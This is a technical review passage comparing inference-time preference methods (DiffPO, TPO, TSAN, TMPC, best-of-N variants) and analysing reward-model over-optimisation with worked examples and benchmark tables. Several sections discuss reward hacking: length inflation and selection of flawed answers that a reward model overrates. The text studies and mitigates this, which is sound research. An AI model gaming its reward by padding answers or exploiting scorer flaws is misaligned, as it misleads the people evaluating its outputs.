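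Chen and colleagues' tables don't include the obvious control, which is Gemma-2-9B answering the prompts without a draft. *SimPO* reports a length-controlled win rate of 51.1% for that model, close to the bottom of the range for rewritten answers. The model also did well on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that its rating there was level with an early GPT-4's.

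The two sets of scores are not quite comparable, because Chen and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% in *SimPO* and 36.8% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Length control doesn't remove this difference, because the regression it uses, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes, can't restore the missing end of a truncated answer. Gemma's own score under the 256-token limit may therefore be higher than 51.1%, in which case rewriting would explain even less of the result.

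The drafts do seem to contribute something. The score for GPT-4o's answers rises from 53.6% to 58.9%, which is also above the 51.1% reported for Gemma. However, without Gemma's score under the same limit, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining the two models.

DiffPO's training may have contributed very little. The paper's appendix gives a learning rate of $10^{-9}$, while *SimPO*'s best run on the same Gemma model used $8 \times 10^{-7}$, 800 times higher. If the smaller figure isn't a misprint, a single pass through the data would hardly have changed the aligners. That would explain why the 8B aligner's scores are so close to those of the model it started from.

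All this undermines the comparison with DPO. DPO's result depends on what Llama-3-8B-SFT can learn from the preference data, whereas the 9B aligner's rewrites of that model's answers also benefit from Google's training of Gemma-2-9B. *SimPO* provides a more even test, since it trained Gemma-2-9B on ArmoRM-ranked answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The model's score rose from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and to 72.4% with SimPO. DiffPO's 9B aligner scored at most 59.7%, when it rewrote drafts by a Llama model already trained with SimPO. The different length limits rule out an exact comparison, but the evidence favours training Gemma over using it as an aligner.

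An aligner can rely more on the answering model if it corrects the answer in small steps. *Stream Aligner* (2025) does this one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting the rest. Its stated aim is to draw out more of the answering model's knowledge and depend less on the aligner's ability.

### Longer answers and slower decoding

For a model that already writes well, the 256-token limit matters more than the aligner. On MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 6.78 with 256 tokens and 7.87 with 512. The 8B aligner raised the score by 0.24 at 256 tokens, lowered it by 0.12 at 512, and made almost no difference at 1,024 and 2,048. The 9B aligner helped at every length, by 0.34 to 0.68 points.

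For these longer answers, Chen and colleagues split the draft into blocks. The aligner revises all the tokens within a block in parallel and works through the blocks in order. They also tried different block sizes on 256-token answers, using the 8B aligner and drafts by Llama-3-8B-SFT:

| Block size (tokens) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Time (seconds) | MT-Bench | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.5 | 3,712 | 6.86 | 1,080 |
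| 32 | 33.5 | 3,471 | 6.96 | 1,012 |
| 64 | 33.5 | 4,614 | 6.84 | 1,390 |
| 128 | 33.0 | 5,510 | 6.81 | 1,520 |
| 256 | 36.2 | 7,520 | 6.77 | 1,937 |

DiffPO's slowest setting was a single 256-token block, even though its main argument for speed is that the aligner revises a whole answer at once. This setting took 7,520 seconds on AlpacaEval 2, or about 9.3 seconds per prompt, while blocks of 32 tokens took 3,471 seconds, or about 4.3 seconds per prompt. A likely reason is that every pass over a long block also recomputes its later tokens, and much of that work is wasted while the earlier tokens are still changing.

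Block size also affects the headline results. The score of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2 comes from the slowest setting, while the same aligner's MT-Bench score of 6.96 comes from the fastest. At the fastest setting, the AlpacaEval 2 score is 33.5%, below best-of-4 at 35.1%. The timings don't include a block size of 1, which would amount to ordinary decoding, so they can't show whether parallel decoding saved any time.

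### The link to RLHF

Chen and colleagues also argue that DiffPO's training serves the same objective as RLHF. They begin with DPO's formula for people's choices, which contains the target distribution π*, and then substitute

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{DiffPO}}(y \mid y', x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

where $y'$ is the draft. The right-hand side is the probability of getting one particular draft and then turning it into $y$. But a system can reach the same final answer from many drafts, so its total probability is a sum:

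$$\pi_{\text{system}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{DiffPO}}(y \mid y', x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

Suppose two drafts are equally likely, and the aligner turns either into the best answer 90% of the time. The system then returns the best answer 90% of the time, but the formula without the sum over drafts gives 45%. For real text, where any particular draft is extremely unlikely, that formula gives almost zero. Ji and colleagues keep the sum in their equation for Aligner and use the single term only as a lower bound.

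The argument would still be incomplete with the sum restored, because nothing in DiffPO's training makes the system's output match π*. The losses contain neither β nor a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Chen and colleagues reply that this deviation is easy to control because the preferred answer derives from the rejected one, but in their data different models wrote the two answers.

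DiffPO's formula for a single rewriting step has a related problem. It makes the probability of a new text $y^{(t)}$ proportional to $p(y^{(t-1)}, x)\,e^{r(x,\,y^{(t)})}$. The first factor doesn't depend on the new text, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The remaining factor favours high-reward text but does nothing to keep it close to the draft or the reference model.

The autoregressive loss trains the aligner to produce the answer that ArmoRM ranks highest among six answers, each from a different model. DiffPO is therefore closer to imitating best-of-6 across several models than to RLHF. People may like the results as much as those of RLHF, but this needs testing because the derivation doesn't establish it. Rewriting has one theoretical advantage over best-of-N, because an aligner can write an answer that the original model would almost never produce. Coverage then depends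 on the aligner's abilities rather than the original model's.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPO needs a more rigorous theory and suggest that future work could combine alignment with the diffusion process more effectively. They also note that the additional model delays every answer, and that good performance is expensive to deploy because results improve with the aligner's size.

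## Test-time preference optimisation: revising answers through written criticism

DiffPO needs a second model to rewrite answers. In test-time preference optimisation (TPO), the model that wrote the answers also criticises and rewrites them, while a reward model selects which answers the first model compares.

### One cycle of TPO

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a question from AlpacaEval 2, "What are some of the best universities for studying robotics?"

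1. Sample. The model writes several answers, five by default.
2. Score. The reward model scores each one. In the example, the lowest score was −6.5, for an answer that named only MIT, and the highest was −0.3, for one that listed five universities.
3. Explain. A prompt shows the model these two answers, labelled "rejected" and "chosen", and asks why one beat the other. The model replied that the chosen answer was more comprehensive. Li and colleagues call this explanation the "textual loss".
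4. Advise. The model turns the explanation into instructions for improving the chosen answer, such as covering student life, job placement rates and links with industry. This is the "textual gradient".
5. Rewrite. The model follows the instructions to write five new answers.

The reward model scores the new answers, and the next round starts from the best and worst answers found so far. After the last round, TPO returns the highest-scoring answer from any round. Two rounds produce 15 answers, two explanations and two sets of instructions.

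### What a textual gradient shares with a real one

The term "textual gradient" comes from research on improving prompts, where it meant feedback on how to improve the current prompt (*How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems*, 2024). Like a mathematical gradient, it suggests a direction in which to improve the current version, and the update can be repeated.

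However, written advice has no step size and can make an answer worse, whereas a small enough step along a nonzero gradient always raises the score. *ToolGrad* (2025) describes textual gradients as feedback from a critic, not mathematical gradients. In TPO, the critic also has to guess the reason for a score, because the reward model outputs only a number. The gap between −0.3 and −6.5 may be due to the extra universities, as assumed in the explanation, or to formatting or tone.

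Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether written feedback works like a gradient, using prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. If it did, training on wrong answers should have made the prompts worse, but they found no significant drop in accuracy. They suggest that the feedback mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning step by step. One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles contained a false rule, that the answer is never "unknown", which helped because the model gave that answer too often.

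The content of the criticism may matter more in TPO than in these experiments, because TPO improves one answer at a time, while the experiments improved one prompt for many questions. Li and colleagues tested this with a control in which the model criticised and revised the best answer without seeing a rejected one. For a model without preference training, the control also raised the reward, but TPO raised it more from the second round onwards. For models with preference training, the control added little, so the contrast with a worse answer seems to help.

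### Results on Llama-3.1-70B-SFT

The main test used Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which had no preference training. The DPO model in the table started from the same weights and learned from the same reward model that guided TPO. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is Meta's own preference-trained model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
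|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| SFT with DPO training | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| SFT with TPO, 2 rounds of 5 | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| SFT with TPO, 5 rounds of 20 | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 71.8 |

Two rounds of TPO took the SFT model well past both trained models, DPO and Instruct, on Arena-Hard. On length-controlled win rate, however, it only matched DPO, given a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and remained below Instruct. Catching up with Instruct took five rounds of 20 answers, or 120 answers per prompt including the initial 20.

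The mathematics result is probably the best evidence that the revisions improve substance, because those answers are either right or wrong. Changing the reward model made little difference. With the Tülu 3 reward model, two rounds gave 33.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 70.5% on Arena-Hard. TPO also helped models that already had preference training. The 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small rose from 45.7% to 53.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

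Li and colleagues also compared two-round TPO with best-of-N on randomly selected prompts from three benchmarks. GPT-4 preferred TPO's answer 65.2% of the time against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60, although TPO generated only 15 answers. This is probably because new instructions can make a rare kind of answer common, which drawing more answers can't do. The instructions also mean that TPO doesn't aim at the target distribution π*. It has no β and no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

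Adding rounds used samples more efficiently than making each round larger. On HH-RLHF, two rounds of 15 answers (45 in total, including the initial answers), three rounds of 10 (40 in total) and four rounds of 5 (25 in total) reached similar rewards. But the rounds must run one after another, so the setting with the fewest answers may not be the fastest.

### The skill TPO presupposes

TPO failed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On HH-RLHF, the average reward of the model's new answers fell as the rounds went on. TPO returns the highest-reward answer from any round, so the reward of the returned answer can't fall, but the extra rounds are largely wasted. Li and colleagues conclude that a model must follow instructions well enough to understand criticism and act on it. They suggest that training small models to write and apply critiques might help.

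TPO depends on a model's ability to follow instructions, which limits how much training it can replace. The 70B model had no preference training, but it had already learned to follow instructions from examples. The 8B model had both kinds of training and still couldn't use the criticism well.

The failure also depends on the task. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran TPO on the same 8B model and found that it improved translations from Chinese into English and Russian, but not German. A missing sentence in a translation may be easier to spot and repair than a weakness in a piece of advice.

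### Combining several good answers

TPO builds each revision on a single chosen answer, so it can miss good points made elsewhere. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, propose a method, TSAN, that combines several answers:

1. Take the four highest-scoring answers.
2. Have the model write an analysis of their strengths and weaknesses.
3. Have it merge them into a new answer, guided by the analysis.
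4. Have it criticise the merged answer and write four revised versions.
5. Score the new answers and start again with the best four found so far.

TSAN's name is another analogy, this time to the attention layers of a language model, which weigh and combine information from different tokens. In TSAN, the "weights" are a written analysis.

On a compressed, 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, TSAN did no better than TPO overall. After five rounds, the length-controlled win rates were 18.6% for TSAN and 18.3% for TPO. TSAN scored higher on Arena-Hard 2, a newer version of the benchmark (8.5% against 6.0%), but lower on MATH-500 (28.2% against 32.0%). Without either method, the compressed model solved only 22.0% of MATH-500, compared with 61.8% for the full model in Li and colleagues' tests. Four-bit compression rarely lowers accuracy this much, so something else in the setup probably differed.

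The results on gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, are more convincing. TSAN raised the length-controlled win rate from 61.6% to 67.9% and the Arena-Hard 2 score from 72.5% to 82.8%, while TPO reached 63.9% and 75.2%. TSAN also raised the reward of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, where TPO had failed. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the model finding it easier to compare concrete answers than to interpret abstract criticism.

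Merging can go wrong, though. In one of the paper's examples, a user invites the model to a dialogue about love, time and consciousness. The merged answer includes headings from the analysis, such as "Key Features Summary", and describes how the "attention mechanism" produced it. The critique then lists the attention mechanism's success as a strength, and some of the revised answers repeat this material.

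### Reusing good passages

Textual Model Predictive Control (TMPC), the method that Wang and colleagues introduce, keeps the good parts of earlier attempts and uses no written criticism. Model predictive control is an engineering technique that plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. TMPC adapts it to text:

1. Write a complete answer and divide it into passages.
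2. Score each passage, and store those above a threshold.
3. Write three new complete answers, with stored passages in the prompt as material to build on.
4. Score the new passages, replace weaker ones in the store, and repeat.

In one example, the model translated three sentences from a Chinese novel. The first and third translations scored well, but the second read "He wasn't an arrogant person", followed by a line about trying his best to resist. The model then rewrote the passage with the two good translations in its prompt. The new second sentence described a man who was no fool and was confident that he could retreat safely, which is much closer to the original.

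The table gives automatic quality scores for translations from Chinese by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Higher is better. The sentence-by-sentence control rewrites each sentence of a first draft separately.

| Method | English | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO, 4 rounds | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| Sentence by sentence | 92.7 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
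| TMPC, 3 rounds | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| DPO training | 90.2 | 82.2 | 93.5 |
| Training on the preferred translations | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |

TMPC beat DPO in two of three languages, and it beat best-of-60 in all three with far fewer samples. The control achieved at least about three quarters of TMPC's gain in each language, so most of the benefit seems to come from working on small pieces. Choosing which passages to keep adds another one or two points.

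On long answers to HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 preferred TMPC to both DPO and best-of-20. TMPC wrote ten answers per prompt, and TPO needed about twice as many model calls to reach a similar reward. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, TMPC solved 61% and TPO 48%. The reward on MBPP was the share of tests a program passed, and the same tests decided the final score, so the result shows how well each method searches with a perfect checker, which preference optimisation doesn't have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TMPC may struggle when the desired answer is far from what the model would normally write.

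### Do the gains come from longer answers?

Comparing the raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 gives a rough idea of how much answer length contributes to the raw win rate. The table shows the change in win rate from each model's ordinary answers, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, TPO, 2 rounds of 5 | +23.7 | +5.2 |
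| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, TPO, 5 rounds of 20 | +38.9 | +10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, TPO | +13.6 | +2.2 |
| Mistral-Small, TPO | +22.0 | +7.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, TSAN | +5.6 | +6.3 |
| Qwen-3-Plus, TSAN | +3.3 | −7.5 |

TPO's length-controlled gain on the Llama and Mistral models is between a sixth and a third of its raw gain. The SFT model's raw win rate was below its length-controlled rate before TPO and above it afterwards, which suggests that its answers went from shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's to longer. The Arena-Hard scores in the main comparison aren't corrected for length, so TPO's 19-point lead over DPO there probably overstates the difference in quality. The length-controlled rate also rose in every TPO test, so length doesn't explain the whole gain. With TSAN, the gain on gpt-oss-20B remains after length control, but on Qwen-3-Plus the raw win rate rises while the length-controlled rate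 clearly falls.

Li and colleagues' examples show answers getting longer when revised. Asked how to get water in the desert, the model wrote one answer of about 250 words describing five methods and another of a single sentence. The critique favoured the long answer for its detail, and the instructions were to add more examples, limitations, tips and references. The revised answer was about 425 words and included advice on water-efficient appliances. More detail doesn't ensure that the answer fits the question. When a user asked for AI tools for 2D animation, the chosen answer included Pencil2D and Krita without mentioning any AI features, and the revision added prices but kept both programs.

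Training can have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how models learn that longer answers reliably earn higher rewards, even when they are no more helpful or accurate. In one experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that accounted for length when assigning rewards raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in average length (1,178 tokens). TPO could use a similar correction when it ranks answers, so that a long answer would become the example for the next round only if its content justified the length.

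## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad but get the top score because of a flaw in the reward model. Best-of-N returns one of them whenever its N draws include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. That is 1% for one draw, 15% for 16 and 63% for 100.

Extra draws also help by finding better answers among the other 99%. A simple example shows both effects. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its position in the reward model's ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are worth 0. The highest-ranked of N draws then has an average true quality of $\frac{N}{N+1} \times 0.99^{N+1}$.

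| N | Flawed answers returned | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The reward model's score keeps rising with more draws, but true quality peaks at about ten and then collapses. This over-optimisation casts doubt on the third of the five claims, that the reward model can be trusted.

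### The scaling study of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers against a proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores.

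The change in the gold score followed a different curve for each method. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the curves were

$$\text{best-of-N: } d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the size of the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at $d = a/b$. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL before it made the same gains, and also before it did the same damage.

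That doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because KL measures every change to the distribution, whether or not it affects quality. In the example above, best-of-16 has a KL of about 1.84 and returns a flawed answer 15% of the time. A trained model could have the same KL if its share of flawed answers rose from 1% to 55% and everything else stayed in proportion. Another could have the same KL because its tone changed, with the share of flawed answers still at 1%.

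Researchers still use the gold-and-proxy design, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) do in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Later work has added theory about when the decline sets in and methods for preventing it. It has also shown that quality doesn't always rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues list three other possibilities, in which quality improves throughout, declines from the first extra draw, or falls first and then recovers. In Schweisthal and colleagues' logged-data experiments, for example, the largest number of draws was always best with the Skywork reward model.

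### Coverage and the limits of any method

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses two quantities to describe how much harm an imperfect reward model can do. The first is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's ordinary answers, $\varepsilon^2$. In the example, the score is wrong by about 1 on 1% of answers, so $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1.

The second quantity measures coverage. Take some better model, $\pi_{\text{good}}$, whose quality one hopes to match, and compute

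$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{good}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{good}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is how many times more likely an answer is under the better model than under the reference model, averaged over the better model's answers. A larger $C$ means worse coverage. If 4% of the reference model's answers are good, and the better model gives only those good answers in the same relative proportions, then $C = 25$.

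The paper proves that no selection method can escape a certain loss. For any method and any $C$ of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of the better model's average reward by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C = 25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shortfall is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no amount of computation removes it, because the average error can be small even when the error on rare answers is large. A mean squared error of 0.01 is compatible with correct scores on 96% of answers and an error of 0.5 on the remaining 4%, which may be the good ones. The bound describes the worst case, so the shortfall may be smaller on most prompts.

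### Why best-of-N gets worse

For best-of-N, the paper bounds the shortfall, up to a constant factor, by

$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of choosing an answer that the reward model overrates. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ its value is 0.4 for 16 draws and 1 for 100, which is the whole scale if rewards run from 0 to 1.

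The paper constructs cases where best-of-N loses about as much as the second term predicts, apart from logarithmic factors, so the term isn't just a weakness of the proof. Even with the ideal N, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 against 0.001. Best-of-N does worse because raising N to find better answers also gives the reward model's mistakes more influence.

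### Pessimistic sampling

The paper's alternative separates the two jobs. It is called inference-time pessimism, and it works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight $\max\big(0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\big)$, where $\hat r$ is its score, and choose the cut-off $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the answers, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

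These weights rise in a straight line with the score, whereas the weights in RLHF's target distribution π* rise exponentially. Suppose 99% of answers score 0.5 and the flawed 1% score 1. At β = 0.1, π* returns a flawed answer 60% of the time and pessimistic sampling 6%. At β = 0.05 the figures are 99.6% and 11%. (The comparison is loose, because β multiplies a different penalty in each method: KL divergence for π*, and for pessimistic sampling the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when an answer becomes much more likely.)

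For a fixed β, extra draws bring the output closer to a fixed distribution, so quality can't fall below a guaranteed level however large N becomes. With a well-chosen β, the method matches the lower bound up to a constant. The paper also notes that π*, the policy RLHF targets, can miss this guarantee at every β, so over-optimisation is partly a problem with the target.

The linear weights have a price. They hold back a rare answer with a deservedly high score just as firmly as a flawed one.

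The table shows results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini generating the answers. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percent, from the model's ordinary answers. Both methods could use up to 8,192 draws.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
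| ArmoRM | 8 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The pessimistic method prevented the damage from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block point out that with a well-chosen N, best-of-N was mostly better in these experiments, because it was either more accurate or needed fewer draws.

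### Is best-of-N optimal after all?

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block re-examined the theory using two different measures and reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. They measured success by the win rate against the reference model instead of the average true reward. They measured the reward model's error by the probability, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, that it disagrees with the true reward about which of two ordinary answers is better.

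The argument for the second change is that reward models learn from comparisons, so the scale of their scores is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which answers best-of-N picks, but it can make the squared error enormous. If most answers are nearly equal in quality, the squared error can also be tiny while many pairs are in the wrong order.

With these measures, best-of-N's shortfall is at most about $N \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$, plus a term for good answers that N draws are unlikely to include. In the worst case, no method using the same samples and scores can improve on best-of-N with the best choice of N by more than a logarithmic factor. The pessimistic method can do far worse on win rate than the best available method.

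The two papers are compatible. On tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, the win rate and the average reward amount to the same thing, and both papers agree that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. GSM8K is such a task, so results on it can't settle the dispute.

For open-ended answers, win rate seems reasonable for judging style and helpfulness but not sensitive enough to rare, serious harm. It records only that an answer lost, so one bad answer in a hundred lowers it by at most one percentage point, whether that answer is clumsy or recommends a lethal dose. Average reward can reflect the difference if someone can quantify it.

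The favourable result also fits benchmarks like AlpacaEval 2 less well, because they measure wins against another model, in this case GPT-4 Turbo, rather than the reference model. Sriraman and Block extend their theorem to such comparisons, but the bound then includes a factor for the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any answer, which can be extremely large for long texts.

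Best-of-N still gets worse at large N under the new measures. The proposed fix is to draw N answers, keep the top 1/M by score, and return one of those at random. M then controls how much influence the reward model has, while increasing N only makes the selection more precise. In the example at the start of this section, picking from the top tenth returns a flawed answer 10% of the time and gives an average true quality of 0.85. This average is slightly better than best-of-N at its peak, and it is the same with 1,000 draws as with a million.

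### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

If quality rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop at the top. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, finds that point from a set of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores. It converts the reward-model scores to positions $u$ between 0 and 1, estimates the average true reward $r(u)$ at each position, and solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

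When this condition holds, one more draw neither helps nor hurts. In the example above, the solution is about 9.5, and nine and ten draws are equally good.

The search relies on a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, which appears to be too general. Suppose answers are good if their scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 40% of the time with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and almost always with 10,000, so the curve turns at least twice. The curve does have at most one turning point if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is hard to know beforehand, so computing the estimate for every N would be wiser than trusting the first solution.

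Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of answers and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as positions in a ranking are, its output is nearly indistinguishable from π*. At the same average reward, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 higher than that of π*. A user can therefore approximate RLHF's target for any β by changing one number. Best-of-Poisson doesn't protect against errors in the reward model. With 100 draws on average, it returns a flawed answer in the example 63% of the time, just like best-of-100, so it also needs HedgeTune.

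One test used 60,000 generated answers to a single prompt, with the true reward set to fall as the score rose only among the top 5%. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where true reward declined, tuning avoided the decline. Where the small reward model's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting ignored the small model and returned an ordinary answer.

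HedgeTune mainly requires the true scores, which can come from people, a judge model or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. One round of calibration is enough as long as the prompts and models stay the same.

### Adapting to each prompt with Best-of-Tails

A single setting for all prompts may select for high reward too strongly on some and too weakly on others. Best-of-Tails, from Hsu and colleagues, adjusts the selection rule for each prompt based on its answers' scores.

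In this method, a "heavy tail" means that many answers score close to the maximum, and a "light tail" means that few do. (In statistics, "heavy tail" more often refers to extreme values that lie far from the rest.) Hsu and colleagues argue that the method should select for high scores more aggressively when the tail is light, since a cautious rule would miss the few high-scoring answers. When the tail is heavy, there is more risk of selecting answers that the reward model has overrated.

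With scores scaled so that the maximum is 1, the method takes the top $K$ of the N answers and computes

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $\kappa_0$ is a typical value of $\hat\kappa$. Suppose the top four of 16 answers score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.84, and the fifth scores 0.80. Then $\hat\kappa$ is 1.15, and with $\kappa_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha$ is 1.92. If the top five scores are 0.54, 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, $\alpha$ is only 1.34.

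The method then picks an answer with probability proportional to $[1 + (\alpha - 1)\,r/\beta]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-N. At $\alpha = 2$ it is linear in $r$, as in pessimistic sampling. When $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential rule is 148 times as likely to pick an answer that scores 1 as one that scores 0.5, while the linear rule is less than twice as likely to do so.

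Hsu and colleagues tested up to 1,024 draws on three sets of exam and mathematics questions and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. In their plots, Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than pessimistic sampling and avoided best-of-N's decline at large numbers of draws. The estimated tails varied widely across 500 AlpacaFarm prompts, which supports adjusting to each prompt.

The method needs no true scores, only the shape of the reward model's score distribution. This is a weakness because the same shape can come from an easy question with many good answers or from a flaw in the reward model that many answers exploit. According to the paper, the tail estimate is also noisy below about 50 draws and can go wrong when scores form several clusters.

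### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The methods so far treat all answers with the same score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead look for signs that a particular score is unreliable. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal state when it reads ordinary answers. The prediction should be good for familiar kinds of text and poor for strange ones, so the size of the error serves as a warning. Best-of-N then chooses the answer with the highest

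$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

The idea reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards a learning system for reaching situations it predicts badly. Training requires prompts and the model's own answers, but no labels.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model. "Peak" is the best result at any N up to 512, and "final" is the result at N = 512. BigBench-Hard is a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K.

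| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | Final | MATH-500: peak | Final | BigBench-Hard: peak | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination was 9.6 points ahead at 512 draws. It also beat the reward model's peak by 3.3 points, which pessimistic sampling rarely did. On the other two sets, familiarity alone did best, so the reward model made the selection worse.

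In an example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The wrong solution also lacked the required format for the final answer, so part of the gain may come from choosing answers in the expected format.

A larger predictor network predicted the reward model's internal states more accurately but reduced accuracy on GSM8K, apparently because it could also predict them for strange answers. Replacing the reward model's internal states with those of a random network worked much less well, reaching at most 74.9% at 512 draws, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's states in the same test.

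A good answer, such as an original poem, might be penalised only because it is unfamiliar. The predictor may also miss flawed answers that are common enough to be familiar. If 1% of a model's ordinary answers exploit a flaw, the predictor's training data will include some of them, and it may learn to treat them as normal. Both problems matter more for open-ended writing than for arithmetic, and Yu and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks.

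### Combining several scorers

If one scorer has flaws, other scorers may not share them. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) take a weighted sum of several models' scores, a method they call a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP). They learn the weights that make correct answers most likely to win on about 200 questions with known answers.

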